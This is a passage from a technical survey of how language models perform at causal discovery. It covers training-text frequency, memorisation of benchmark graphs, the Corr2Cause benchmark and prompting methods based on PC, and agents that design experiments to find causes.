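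One possible explanation for how language models infer causes from variable names is that their training text states the causal facts outright. A researcher could learn that altitude affects temperature by analysing measurements from many mountains, or by reading Wikipedia. A model trained on many sentences that state such facts learns which causal statements tend to go with which questions. It can then recite the right answer without inferring anything from measurements. This would also explain many of its mistakes, since people write false causal claims too.

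Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. Proving this would require tracing the facts to their source in the training data, showing that they were the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models give them. Zečević and colleagues considered the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult, and tested only the last.

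One study tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models on every pair of variables in six small graphs, using five wordings of the question. GPT-4's average F1 was between 0.51 and 0.64 on five of the graphs. On one of these, a lung cancer graph with five variables and four arrows, its average structural Hamming distance (SHD, which counts errors in the arrows) was 7.4, worse than the 4 that a graph with no arrows would have had. The test was harsh, however, because three of the five wordings asked only whether two variables were related, so the answers could not show a direction. On the sixth graph, about a burglar alarm, GPT-4 often declined to answer questions about the variables "John calls" and "Mary calls", which was reasonable because the questions gave only names and it had no information about John or Mary.

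A simple lookup did about as well as GPT-3. Zečević and colleagues took 16,567 cause-and-effect pairs from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and wrote each as a sentence in both the correct and reversed directions. For every possible arrow, a program found the most similar sentence and drew the arrow if that sentence was correct. The lookup had a higher F1 score than GPT-3 on four of the six graphs. Retrieving stated facts is therefore enough to explain GPT-3's scores, although GPT-3 may have reached its answers in some other way.

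Correct answers about relations that no training text states would count against the conjecture. *Causal Parrots* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. But the prompt stated the links in these chains, so GPT-4 only had to combine them. To test whether a model can infer an unstated relation from names alone, researchers have to establish what its training text contains.

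### Counting causal statements in the training text

Feng and colleagues counted causal statements in the training text of OLMo and BLOOM, two of the few language models whose developers let outsiders search that text. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across all the relations they searched for in the two texts, correct statements were on average about 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

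They then tested versions of both models with about 7 billion parameters on 2,714 true relations from two databases, on the same relations reversed, and on the variable pairs in six published graphs. They grouped the relations by how often the training text stated them and compared the groups' average F1. The rank correlation between frequency and average F1 was between 0.81 and 0.97 for both models on all three test sets. Averaging within each group hides the variation between individual relations, so frequency would predict a single answer less well than these figures suggest.

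This correlation may itself be confounded. For example, relations that people often write about may also involve simpler words. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 100 invented relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of these relations into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times and trained OLMo further on those documents. F1 rose with each increase in frequency. Because they chose the frequencies and the words had no prior meaning, this result is much better evidence that repetition itself improves the answers.

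In a further experiment, the researchers stated each correct relation 1,000 times and added up to 1,000 statements of its reverse. They measured the model's confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it answered yes. Confidence in the correct relation tended to fall as the reversed statements became more common, and also when the researchers added denials, such as "X does not cause Y". The published version of the paper, *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2025), concludes that the models recognise common causal relations well but have limited ability to generalise to new or rare ones.

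A single appearance in the training text may not help. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested models on causal questions about texts inside and outside the Pile, a large public training collection, and found that they did no better on texts from the collection. It also cites evidence that reliable memorisation takes 100 or more repetitions. These findings are compatible with the results for OLMo and BLOOM, which concern how often a relation appears rather than whether it appears.

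A causal relation that usually holds can fail in a particular setting. Heavy rain causes flooding in a city with poor drainage, but light rain in a well-drained city may not. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o to help write contexts that strengthened or weakened known relations, and human annotators checked them. GPT-4o affirmed 87 percent of the ConceptNet relations when given no context, 96 percent in a strengthening context and 35 percent in a weakening one. It was mostly right to change its answers. But a graph drawn from variable names alone leaves out the setting, so it would be the same for both cities even though their data could differ.

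To handle rare and recent relations, a model can consult the literature before it answers. *Causal Graph Discovery with Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) describes a method that first extracts associations between factors from retrieved texts and then checks whether each is causal. The resulting graph can change when new studies appear. The accuracy of its arrows still depends on whether the retrieved studies established causation, but a reader can at least look those studies up.

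### Old graphs and new ones

Many of the graphs on which language models seemed to beat PC and GES are decades old and available on public websites. The ALARM network from the section on PC is one of them. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 had memorised such graphs by giving it part of a graph, or only its name, and asking for the rest.

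GPT-4 reproduced every variable and every arrow in the lung cancer and burglar alarm graphs when given only their names. Nobody could deduce from the title "cancer" which five variables a textbook had chosen, so memorization is the only plausible explanation. GPT-4 also listed all 37 variables of the separate ALARM graph, but its F1 score for the arrows was 0.43.

A different test gave GPT-4 all the variable names and none of the arrows. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the same two small graphs and on Asia, a 1988 graph about lung disease. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because someone with medical knowledge could draw most of these arrows without having seen the graph.

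For comparison, Srivastava and colleagues collected four graphs that appeared after 2021, when the training data of their version of GPT-4 ended. With breadth-first prompting, the model's F1 score was 0.93 on Asia, which has eight variables, and 0.54 on a newer Alzheimer's graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows. Babakov and colleagues found a similar gap on graphs of up to ten variables. GPT-4o made 0.06 errors per true arrow on the graphs it could reproduce from their source alone, and 0.80 on the others.

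These gaps reflect differences in difficulty as well as memorisation. The group that GPT-4o could reproduce contained only two graphs, Asia and the lung cancer graph, both small and simple. The Alzheimer's graph is harder to guess. Five experts drew it separately and disagreed substantially, and the reference graph keeps every arrow that at least two of them drew. A well-informed person who had never seen the graph might also score far below 0.93 against it.

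A new graph can also contain relations that were already known. People wrote about how ageing affects the brain long before anyone drew the Alzheimer's graph, so a causal parrot could get some of the graph's arrows right. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that recent studies mix familiar relations with new ones. A test of the parrot argument would have to score the familiar and new relations separately.

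When a memorisation test asks a model to complete a dataset, a low score may reflect the prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model knows nothing about the variables. Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 all the variable names for the Alzheimer's graph and asked it to complete the named dataset, and its F1 was zero. Breadth-first prompting with the same names gave an F1 above 0.5.

*Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) looks for memorisation in another way, by comparing breadth-first prompting with a method that relies more on data. The gap was smaller on CHILD, a standard benchmark graph, than on a dataset the researchers had altered so that models were unlikely to have seen it. This is consistent with memory helping breadth-first prompting on CHILD, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

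### Adding the model's graph to PC

Srivastava and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They first obtained a graph from GPT-4 by breadth-first prompting, then ran PC with two changes. PC could not delete any edge that GPT-4 had proposed, even if a test found the two variables independent, and it kept the directions GPT-4 had given. PC's usual rules then directed the remaining edges. These are the F1 scores on nonlinear data, with Fisher's test in PC:

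| Graph | Variables | PC | GPT-4 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 11 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 11 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Swedish bus delays | 11 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19 complications | 63 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

(GPT-4's score on the Alzheimer's graph is 0.56 here and 0.54 in the comparison with Asia.)

Combining PC with GPT-4 can find arrows that neither finds alone. The smaller COVID-19 graph has 20 arrows. The published recall figures imply that PC found one of them, GPT-4 found nine and the combination found 16. This is probably because PC had detected some of the links but could not determine their direction, and GPT-4's arrows gave PC's orientation rules a starting point. However, nine of the combination's 25 arrows were wrong, compared with one of GPT-4's ten.

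Fisher's test was poorly suited to these nonlinear data, but even with the kernel test, PC's F1 was only 0.27 on the Alzheimer's graph, 0.15 on the smaller COVID-19 graph and 0.33 on the bus graph. On a linear version of the bus data, PC with the kernel test scored 0.72, and adding GPT-4's graph did not change the score, so how much the model helps depends on how well the tests already work.

All these scores measure agreement with experts. Srivastava and colleagues simulated much of the data from the experts' graphs, computing each variable from its direct causes and adding noise. If the experts drew an arrow backwards, the simulated data would reflect that error, and a method would score higher for repeating it. For the buses, nobody knows the true graph, and experts specified only some arrows that must exist and some that must not.

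PC could not delete GPT-4's edges, so the data could do little to correct GPT-4's mistakes. The published bus figures do not quite fit this rule, since they imply about 16 arrows in GPT-4's graph and only 11 in the combined one. Srivastava and colleagues also tried removing edges afterwards according to their p-values, which lowered F1. But as they describe the procedure, it removed the edges with the smallest p-values first, and those have the strongest evidence of dependence. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether tests could remove a model's false arrows.

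In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that no method should let a language model decide which causal relations exist. They say that models trained to predict text from correlations have no theoretical basis for causal reasoning, and that using their answers as prior knowledge makes causal discovery unreliable. The first point does not show that the answers are wrong. An encyclopedia cannot reason about causes either, but it is still a good source for many of them. The second point depends on how often models are wrong and whether anyone can tell which answers to distrust.

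### Too many arrows

CausalGraphBench gives an idea of how often models err on less familiar graphs. Babakov and colleagues collected 35 graphs, 21 of them from academic papers instead of public repositories, and gave models a short description of each graph and its variables. They reported the structural Hamming distance (SHD) divided by the number of true arrows, counting a reversed arrow as two errors. A graph with no arrows always scores 1 on this measure.

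On graphs with up to ten variables, GPT-4o scored 1.67 with pairwise prompting, 1.16 with breadth-first prompting and 0.65 with a single prompt for the whole graph (lower is better). Pairwise prompting missed 18 percent of the true arrows but added about three false arrows for every two true ones in the reference graph. Across all 35 graphs, the single prompt scored 1.0, no better than a blank graph.

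Babakov and colleagues suggest that asking a model about two variables at a time leads it to exaggerate the link between them. Their pairwise prompt also asked only whether a causal relationship existed, not whether it was direct, so a model that correctly recognised an indirect cause would have added a false arrow to the graph.

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, explicitly about direct causes in six graphs from CausalGraphBench. They used five styles of prompt, some of which added definitions of the variables, worked examples or a request for brief reasoning. The main problem was still that the models proposed too many arrows. Averaged over the prompts, recall was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph.

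The researchers sorted the pairs that have no arrow from A to B in the reference graph, and counted how often a model claimed that A directly causes B:

| Relation in the reference graph | Share called a direct cause | Share of these errors with stated confidence of 80 percent or more |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
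| Any other relation, or none | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The models were more likely to draw a false arrow between two variables that were causally related in some other way. But pairs in the last row are so numerous that they account for nearly nine in ten of the false arrows. Confusing direct with indirect causes therefore explains only a small part of the excess.

The percentages also depend heavily on one graph, Munin1, which supplied more than four-fifths of all the questions. It concerns the diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders, and its 186 variables have code-like names. The pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, because the false-positive rate was higher for indirect causes than for other pairs in all six graphs, and higher for reversed arrows in five. Kumar and colleagues also point out that each graph comes from a single published source, and that some of the "false" arrows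 might be defensible.

Asking the model to choose between A → B, B → A and no direct link did not reliably help. With this question, Llama 3.3, one of the larger models, found an average of 80 percent of the true arrows across four graphs, up from 8 percent. But it also added so many false arrows that its graphs were much further from the reference graphs than before.

Larger models did better on five of the six graphs. The gain was greatest on a version of Asia, where their average F1 was 0.68, against 0.48 for the smaller models. But five of the 12 models could reproduce most of that graph's variables from its source alone, so some of the gain may come from memory. On Munin1, both groups averaged 0.03. The newest models in the test were from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families. The strongest proprietary models of late 2026 might make fewer errors, but none of the tests described here included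 them.

### Which answers to trust

A high error rate would matter less if a model's confidence showed which arrows were wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared four measures of confidence by estimating, for each one, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A measure no better than chance would score 0.5.

| Measure | Calculation | Smaller models | Larger models |
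|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The number from 0 to 100 that the model gives with its answer | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Internal scores | The model's scores for "yes" and "no", converted to probabilities | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agreement across prompts | The share of the five prompt styles that give the majority answer | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Agreement across models | The share of similar-sized models that give the majority answer | 0.69 | 0.70 |

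Stated confidence tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. The internal scores were often close to 100 percent whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement worked better on average, but the differences between the measures were not statistically significant. The researchers' test could not have found a significant difference with only six graphs, because the smallest p-value it can produce after correction for six comparisons is 0.1875, which is also the smallest they found. More graphs would be needed to tell whether the advantage of agreement is real.

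Requiring agreement between prompts can at least remove some false arrows. When the researchers kept only the larger models' arrows that at least four of the five prompts supported, the number of arrows fell by 45 percent and precision rose from 0.25 to 0.33, so about two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong. F1 hardly changed because the filter also removed some true arrows. It can't catch a mistake that every prompt produces, which might happen when the training text often repeats a false causal claim.

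## Language models given the independences: PC's logic as the answer key

When a language model correctly says that smoking causes lung cancer, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model reasoned or remembered. Jin and colleagues' benchmark, Corr2Cause, uses abstract variables such as A, B and C instead of named ones, so facts the model has read elsewhere can't help. Each item gives a list of correlations and independences among the variables, and a causal claim about two of them. The model has to decide whether the claim follows from the list.

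### The labelling rule

Jin and colleagues began with all 6,325 DAGs of two to six variables and grouped them into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes. For each class, a program used d-separation to list the correlations and independences as a premise, then combined that premise with claims about each pair of variables: that one directly causes the other, that one causes the other only indirectly, that they have a common cause, or that they have a common effect. A claim is valid if it is true in every DAG in the class, and invalid otherwise.

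The four-variable example from the section on PC makes a valid item:

- **Premise:** A, B, C and D form a closed system. Every pair correlates, except that A is independent of B. A and D are independent given C, and given B and C. B and D are independent given C, and given A and C.
- **Claim:** C directly causes D.

As the section on PC showed, only one DAG fits these facts: A → C ← B, and C → D. It contains C → D, so the claim is valid.

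Leaving out B makes the same claim invalid. The premise now says that A, C and D all correlate, and that A and D are independent given C. Three DAGs fit:

| Claim | A → C → D | A ← C → D | A ← C ← D | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C directly causes D | True | True | False | Invalid |
| A causes D indirectly | True | False | False | Invalid |
| A and D have a common cause | False | True | False | Invalid |
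| A and D have a common effect | False | False | False | Invalid |

In the system that produced these facts, C does cause D. "Invalid" therefore means that the claim doesn't follow from the premise, though it may still be true. A model that stops after finding one graph in which the claim holds will get this item wrong.

Only three of the 90 three-variable items are valid, and all three have the premise that two independent variables both correlate with a third. The full dataset has 207,972 items, of which 18.57 percent are valid. Nearly all the items in it have six variables, but the 1,162 test items are split about evenly between five and six variables, with a few that have fewer.

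### The first results

GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.1 out of 100 in 2023, compared with 20.4 for random guessing and 26.4 for answering "valid" every time. About four in five of the claims that GPT-4 accepted did not follow from the premise. The best of the 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without further training scored 33.4. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85 percent of the time.

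After fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, the best model, a version of RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 94.7. Its F1 fell to 55.5 when Jin and colleagues reworded the claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they instead renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y. Neither change affects the logic, so much of the original score must have come from patterns in the wording. Renaming hurt performance most on claims about indirect causes.

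### Leading a model through PC

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces PC-SubQ, a method that changes the questions without changing the models. It divides the task into eight fixed questions that follow the steps of PC and end with one about the claim itself. Each question comes with worked examples and usually only the answer to the previous question, so that the model isn't distracted by its earlier reasoning. The method takes 16 model calls per item.

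PC-SubQ had the highest F1 for all five models tested. With Google's PaLM 2, it scored 64, against 30 for a single prompt with worked examples. It also beat a prompt that just told the model to apply the PC algorithm. Renaming the variables in the prompts did not lower the score, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. PaLM 2 was nearly always right with up to four variables but did worse with five or six.

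Models trained to reason at length before answering needed less help. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar described PC in one prompt and got an F1 of 66.3 from OpenAI's o3-mini. Splitting the work into four prompts, as described in the section on PC, raised this to 83.8 and nearly tripled the text processed per item, from about 4,000 tokens to 11,000. With four prompts, o3-mini's F1 was 100 for the skeleton, 99 for the v-structures, 95 after Meek's rules and 84 for the claims. Part of the final drop comes from earlier errors, since one wrong arrow can change the verdict on several claims.

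Llama 3.3, an older kind of model, failed much earlier in the procedure, at the skeleton. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar looked at about 100 items on which it had made skeleton mistakes. The premise contained an average of 2.9 independence statements about each edge it got wrong and 4.1 about each edge it got right. The model seems to have treated the statements as evidence to be weighed, although a single one is enough to remove an edge.

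Writing down a graph before answering also helps. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), this raised the F1 of Qwen3-32B from 32.7 to 48.3. In a later version of the method, described in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), the model fills in a form with the skeleton, separating sets, v-structures, arrows and undirected edges, then checks the claim against its own graph.

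One of their test items shows what can go wrong without the form. It has five variables and these independences: A and B; B and D given A and C; D and E given A and C; and C and E given A and B. The claim is that A and C have a common effect. A and B share the neighbours C and E, so A → C ← B and A → E ← B. Rule R1 then gives C → D, and R2 gives A → D, because the reverse would complete a loop. D is a common effect of A and C, so the claim is valid. Qwen3.5-27B, with instructions for PC in a single prompt, wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, wrongly removed the edge between A and D, and answered no. With the form, it answered correctly. (PC-SubQ's steps have a counterpart of R1 but not of R2, so even a model that followed them perfectly would leave A — D undirected.)

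These are the F1 scores since 2023:

| Model | Published | One prompt | Steps or graph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 29.1 | |
| PaLM 2 | December 2024 | 30 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | May 2025 | 32.7 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2025 | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| o3-mini | July 2025 | 66.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | September 2026 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | September 2026 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2026 | 85.4 | 88.6 |

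The single prompts used from July 2025 onward explain PC, while GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B got only the question, so better prompts account for some of the rise in that column. The scores for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 also come from an older test set that contained duplicates.

Sun and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6-terra, a newer model, and report its accuracy but not its F1. It was right on about 91 percent of the 1,162 items. The run never reached the second step on 64 items, which were counted as errors, and the model was right on about 96 percent of the rest. None of these tests included the largest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

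The newer models are also much less sensitive to wording than the fine-tuned ones. In one run, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73.0 with a single prompt on the original items, 72.3 with renamed variables and 75.4 with reworded claims. Larger graphs are harder for it. On 300 items with seven variables, its F1 was 28 with a single prompt and 92 when it wrote down the graph first.

To test whether the model uses the graph it writes, Sun and colleagues hid the premise and swapped in a different valid CPDAG that gave the claim the opposite label. The answer changed in 173 of 192 cases, compared with two when they only reordered the graph's entries. Asking the model to write out its PC analysis in ordinary prose before answering gave a lower score than the single prompt, so the benefit did not come just from the extra step.

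### Whether fine-tuning has to fail

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the early failures were unavoidable. Their theorem covers fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and learning from examples in the prompt. It treats the model as a scoring rule, ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is a list of features of the premise, the claim and a possible answer, and w is a list of weights. Suppose that the features for the right and wrong answers have a normalised similarity of at least 1 − δ. The two scores then differ by at most

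Bκ√(2δ),

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. The premise grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, d, while the text that separates a right answer from a wrong one stays short. Roy and Parbhoo conclude that δ shrinks like 1/d² and the gap between the scores like 1/d.

The main assumption is that training adjusts the weights but leaves the features fixed, which is a good approximation for some very wide networks. Real fine-tuning can change the features, and Roy and Parbhoo leave open whether that would remove the obstacle. The proof also assumes, without stating it, that the two feature lists have the same overall size. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem limits the size of the gap but not its sign, so a model that picks the higher-scoring answer can still be right by a tiny margin.

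The argument also isn't specific to causation and would apply equally to any yes-or-no question whose answer depends on a few words in a long text. Roy and Parbhoo illustrate it with a chain, V1 → V2 → V3, and a fork, V1 ← V2 → V3. These two DAGs are Markov equivalent, so they give the same premise. Under Corr2Cause's rule, any claim therefore gets the same label for both, not opposite labels as Roy and Parbhoo say.

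The theorem therefore doesn't establish a limit on current models, and the scores above 85 from prompting alone are hard to reconcile with such a limit, at least for six variables. There is also some evidence that broader training carries over to new tasks. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on about 66,600 causal questions of 18 types, written as symbols, code and stories. On seven benchmarks outside the training data, including Corr2Cause, these models did better on average than models trained on two narrower sets of causal questions.

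Roy and Parbhoo also extended Corr2Cause to graphs of 7 to 24 variables. A RoBERTa-Large model fine-tuned on 1.3 million of the new items was 70 percent accurate on graphs of 7 to 10 variables and 35 percent accurate on graphs of 21 to 24. Their alternative, A-CBO, has a language model propose graphs and answer questions such as whether D would change if someone set the value of A. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. With GLM-5.1, A-CBO was right 80 percent of the time on the largest graphs.

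It is unclear how good that is. Roy and Parbhoo state that every test item is invalid. If so, a program that always answered "invalid" would score 100 percent. But their description of the dataset lists between 16 and 46 percent of items as valid.

A-CBO also doesn't fit the labelling rule well. Nobody carries out the interventions, so the model's answers about them can only come from the premise. In the three-variable item above, the premise doesn't determine what would happen to D if someone set C. If A-CBO chose A → C → D anyway and judged the claim against that one graph, it would accept "C directly causes D", which the answer key marks as invalid.

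### What the answer key takes for granted

Corr2Cause tests deduction from a list of facts that are correct by construction. A program can do this perfectly for graphs this small, and Sun and colleagues used one to produce their reference graphs. Sgouritsa and colleagues point out that a language model could call such a program, and would only have to translate the premise into the right input. High scores are evidence that a model can follow the rules of causal discovery without help. They are weak evidence that its claims about real data are right, because real premises can be false or incomplete.

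The labels depend heavily on the statement that the system is closed, which rules out hidden variables. If hidden common causes were possible, the three valid three-variable items would all become invalid, because hidden variables could produce both correlations in the premise. In the four-variable item, "C directly causes D" would remain valid, for the reasons given in the section on FCI, but "A directly causes C" would not. Jin and colleagues suggest a harder version of the benchmark, based on FCI, in which models would have to infer hidden confounders.

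The answer key also depends on faithfulness. Given the independences from the window and heating example, it would mark "the temperature directly causes the heating" as valid, so a model with a perfect score would reverse that arrow, as PC did.

Sampling error can mislead even a perfect reasoner. In a table of 60 rows from the four-variable example, Fisher's test often finds A and C independent given D. A model given that error as a premise would correctly deduce the false conclusion that neither A nor C directly causes the other. Test results from a real table may also contradict each other, so that no DAG fits them all. Every premise in Corr2Cause comes from a DAG, so a high score doesn't show whether a model would detect such a contradiction or confidently report a graph anyway.

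## Language-model agents and classical algorithms on the same data

Corr2Cause supplies a list of correct independences, but an analyst with real data has to infer them. By 2025 language models could attempt this too. A language-model agent repeatedly runs code or requests an experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next. Researchers can therefore give an agent and an algorithm the same data and score the causal graph each produces against the same reference.

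### Graphs from a few rows and a few experiments

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 48 simulated systems with four to seven variables and five to nine arrows. The relations were linear with Gaussian noise, there were no hidden common causes, and the researchers discarded systems that came close to violating faithfulness. Each method received 15 to 50 rows of observational data. It could then run a few experiments, each fixing one variable at a chosen value and returning 10 to 25 new rows. The budget was the smallest number of experiments that could direct every undirected edge in the true CPDAG, plus up to two extra.

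The classical method was PC followed by a greedy rule for choosing experiments. The rule picks the variable with the most undirected edges, sets it to 3 above its mean, and checks which neighbours' means move by more than 0.5. If PC returned A — C — D for the four-variable example without B, the rule would pick C. D's mean should rise by 3 while A's stays the same, so one experiment gives A → C → D. The rule is crude because, with 25 observational and 15 experimental rows, chance alone would move A's mean by more than 0.5 about one time in eight.

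These are the averages over all 48 systems. The random graphs come from a program that knows only the number of variables:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with greedy experiments | 66.9% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 4.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.0% | 29.6% | 31.7% | 7.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.3% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 9.27 |
| Random graph | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 8.18 |
| No arrows | | 0% | 0% | 6.83 |

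PC drew few arrows, and most of them were right. Sonnet found nearly as many of the true arrows, but about two-thirds of the arrows it drew were wrong. Measured by SHD, both language models' graphs were further from the true graph than a graph with no arrows would be.

The precision figures overstate the accuracy of any method that sometimes draws no arrows. In these systems a randomly drawn arrow would be right about 29 percent of the time, so the published 35 percent precision for random graphs makes sense only if an empty graph counts as 100 percent precise. The same scoring may have raised PC's 66.9 percent. SHD does not have this problem, and PC's lead over Sonnet is also more statistically secure on SHD than on precision.

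PC's advantage depends on the number of rows. With 15 rows, its test treats any correlation below about 0.51 as zero. Sonnet had a higher F1 than PC at that size on both the smaller graphs (36.9 versus 30.7 percent) and the larger ones (31.9 versus 15.2 percent), although each group contained only eight systems.

PC's F1 rose from 13.6 percent without experiments to 42.7 percent with them, while Sonnet's fell from 36.1 to 31.7 percent. Sonnet's large lead on observational data is partly due to the scoring, which gives PC no credit for edges it correctly leaves undirected. The random graphs also scored higher than PC on observational data.

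Sonnet may also have had a cue that PC ignores, which is the variance of each variable. Within each group of systems, every variable's noise has the same variance and every effect has a size between 0.5 and 2, so variances tend to rise along the causal order, as explained in the section on NOTEARS. A model that reads the raw rows could notice which columns vary most. Deb and colleagues did not run sortnregress, which would have shown how well a method can do with that cue alone.

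Giving the models tools to compute correlations and run Fisher's test did not improve their graphs. Sonnet's F1 with experiments fell to 28.0 percent and GPT-5.4's to 18.8 percent, because both spent their turns on tests, ran fewer experiments and directed fewer edges.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test in which an agent designs and pays for its own experiments. The agent has to find the direct causes of one outcome and estimate their effects. The variable names are random strings, so the agent can't rely on remembered facts. Observational rows are cheap, and experimental rows cost more. An experiment can set several variables at once, so the agent can change one and hold the rest fixed.

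Holding the other variables fixed matters because the task is to find direct causes. Suppose D is the outcome in the four-variable example. Raising A by 1 raises D by 1, so an agent that changes only A will see a real effect and may report A as a direct cause. If it holds B and C fixed while raising A, D does not change.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret good experiments when given them. It found exactly the right direct causes in 14 of 15 systems when the experiments held the other candidates fixed, compared with 9 of the same 15 when the experiments left the other variables free, even though it could have obtained more data in the second case. With only 15 systems, this difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent threshold. But in another test, where Sonnet had the true graph and needed only to estimate the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in 15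 attempts.

Liu and colleagues then traced wrong answers in 3,802 runs on linear systems to the first step that failed. They attributed 94.4 percent of these errors to experimental design, meaning that the agent never tested the variable, tested it without holding the others fixed, or used too few rows. The figure for nonlinear systems was 84.5 percent.

These percentages depend on a debatable rule that counts only experiments as evidence. No variable is hidden in these systems, so a suitable regression on the observational rows would also identify the direct causes. When Liu and colleagues ran that regression on the rows each agent had already collected, and credited the agent with the result, the share of errors due to design fell from 94.0 to 31.3 percent. (The starting figure is slightly lower because some runs had no stored rows.) Most of the rest then counted as failures to analyse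 data the agent already had. Sonnet 4.6 made most of the errors in the count, so the percentages are weak evidence of how other models fail.

Short scripts identified direct causes more reliably than language-model agents did. On five small systems, a script that used only observational rows found exactly the right direct causes in 296 of 300 trials, with a fifth of the default budget. Six language models together did so in 16 of 48 trials, usually with a larger budget than the script had. On nonlinear systems at the default budget, a script succeeded 94 percent of the time and the agents 37.5 percent. The people who wrote the scripts knew what kind of system to expect, but the agents also had a description of it.

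The pooled figures hide large differences between models. The study covered 13:

- **Anthropic:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without extended thinking, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1
- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra
- **Google:** Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview
- **Others:** DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Plus and Qwen3.8 Max

In one comparison on linear systems, GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right causes every time. In another comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 93 percent of the time. Three models ran controlled experiments only when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and even then their success rates ranged from 40 to 87 percent. A larger budget changed how agents experimented less than the procedure did. A budget 125 times larger raised exact recovery on linear systems from 17 to 78 percent, but only 15 percent of the runs at that budget included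 a controlled experiment.

### Repairing a system and predicting a value

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, give agents a more practical task. Output has dropped in a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other production system, and the agent has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses does not help. A fix passes if it recovers at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement, and a full pass also requires a correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed fully on 43 percent of 54 systems, GPT-6.1 Sol on 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 on 17 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick all scored below 4 percent.

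When scored only on whether the fix worked, Astra succeeded on 53 percent of the systems. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and tested the top three succeeded on 51 percent. The best script that used a discovered graph to choose what to test used one from PC and succeeded on 46 percent. PC's graph may have added little because both scripts tested their candidates, and an experiment can correct a poor first guess. The scripts also kept all their data, whereas an agent had only its latest result and its own notes unless it reloaded earlier data with code. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its rate of full passes rose from 41 to 56 percent. Neither script could fix systems with two independent causes, and no agent fixed more than 6 percent of them.

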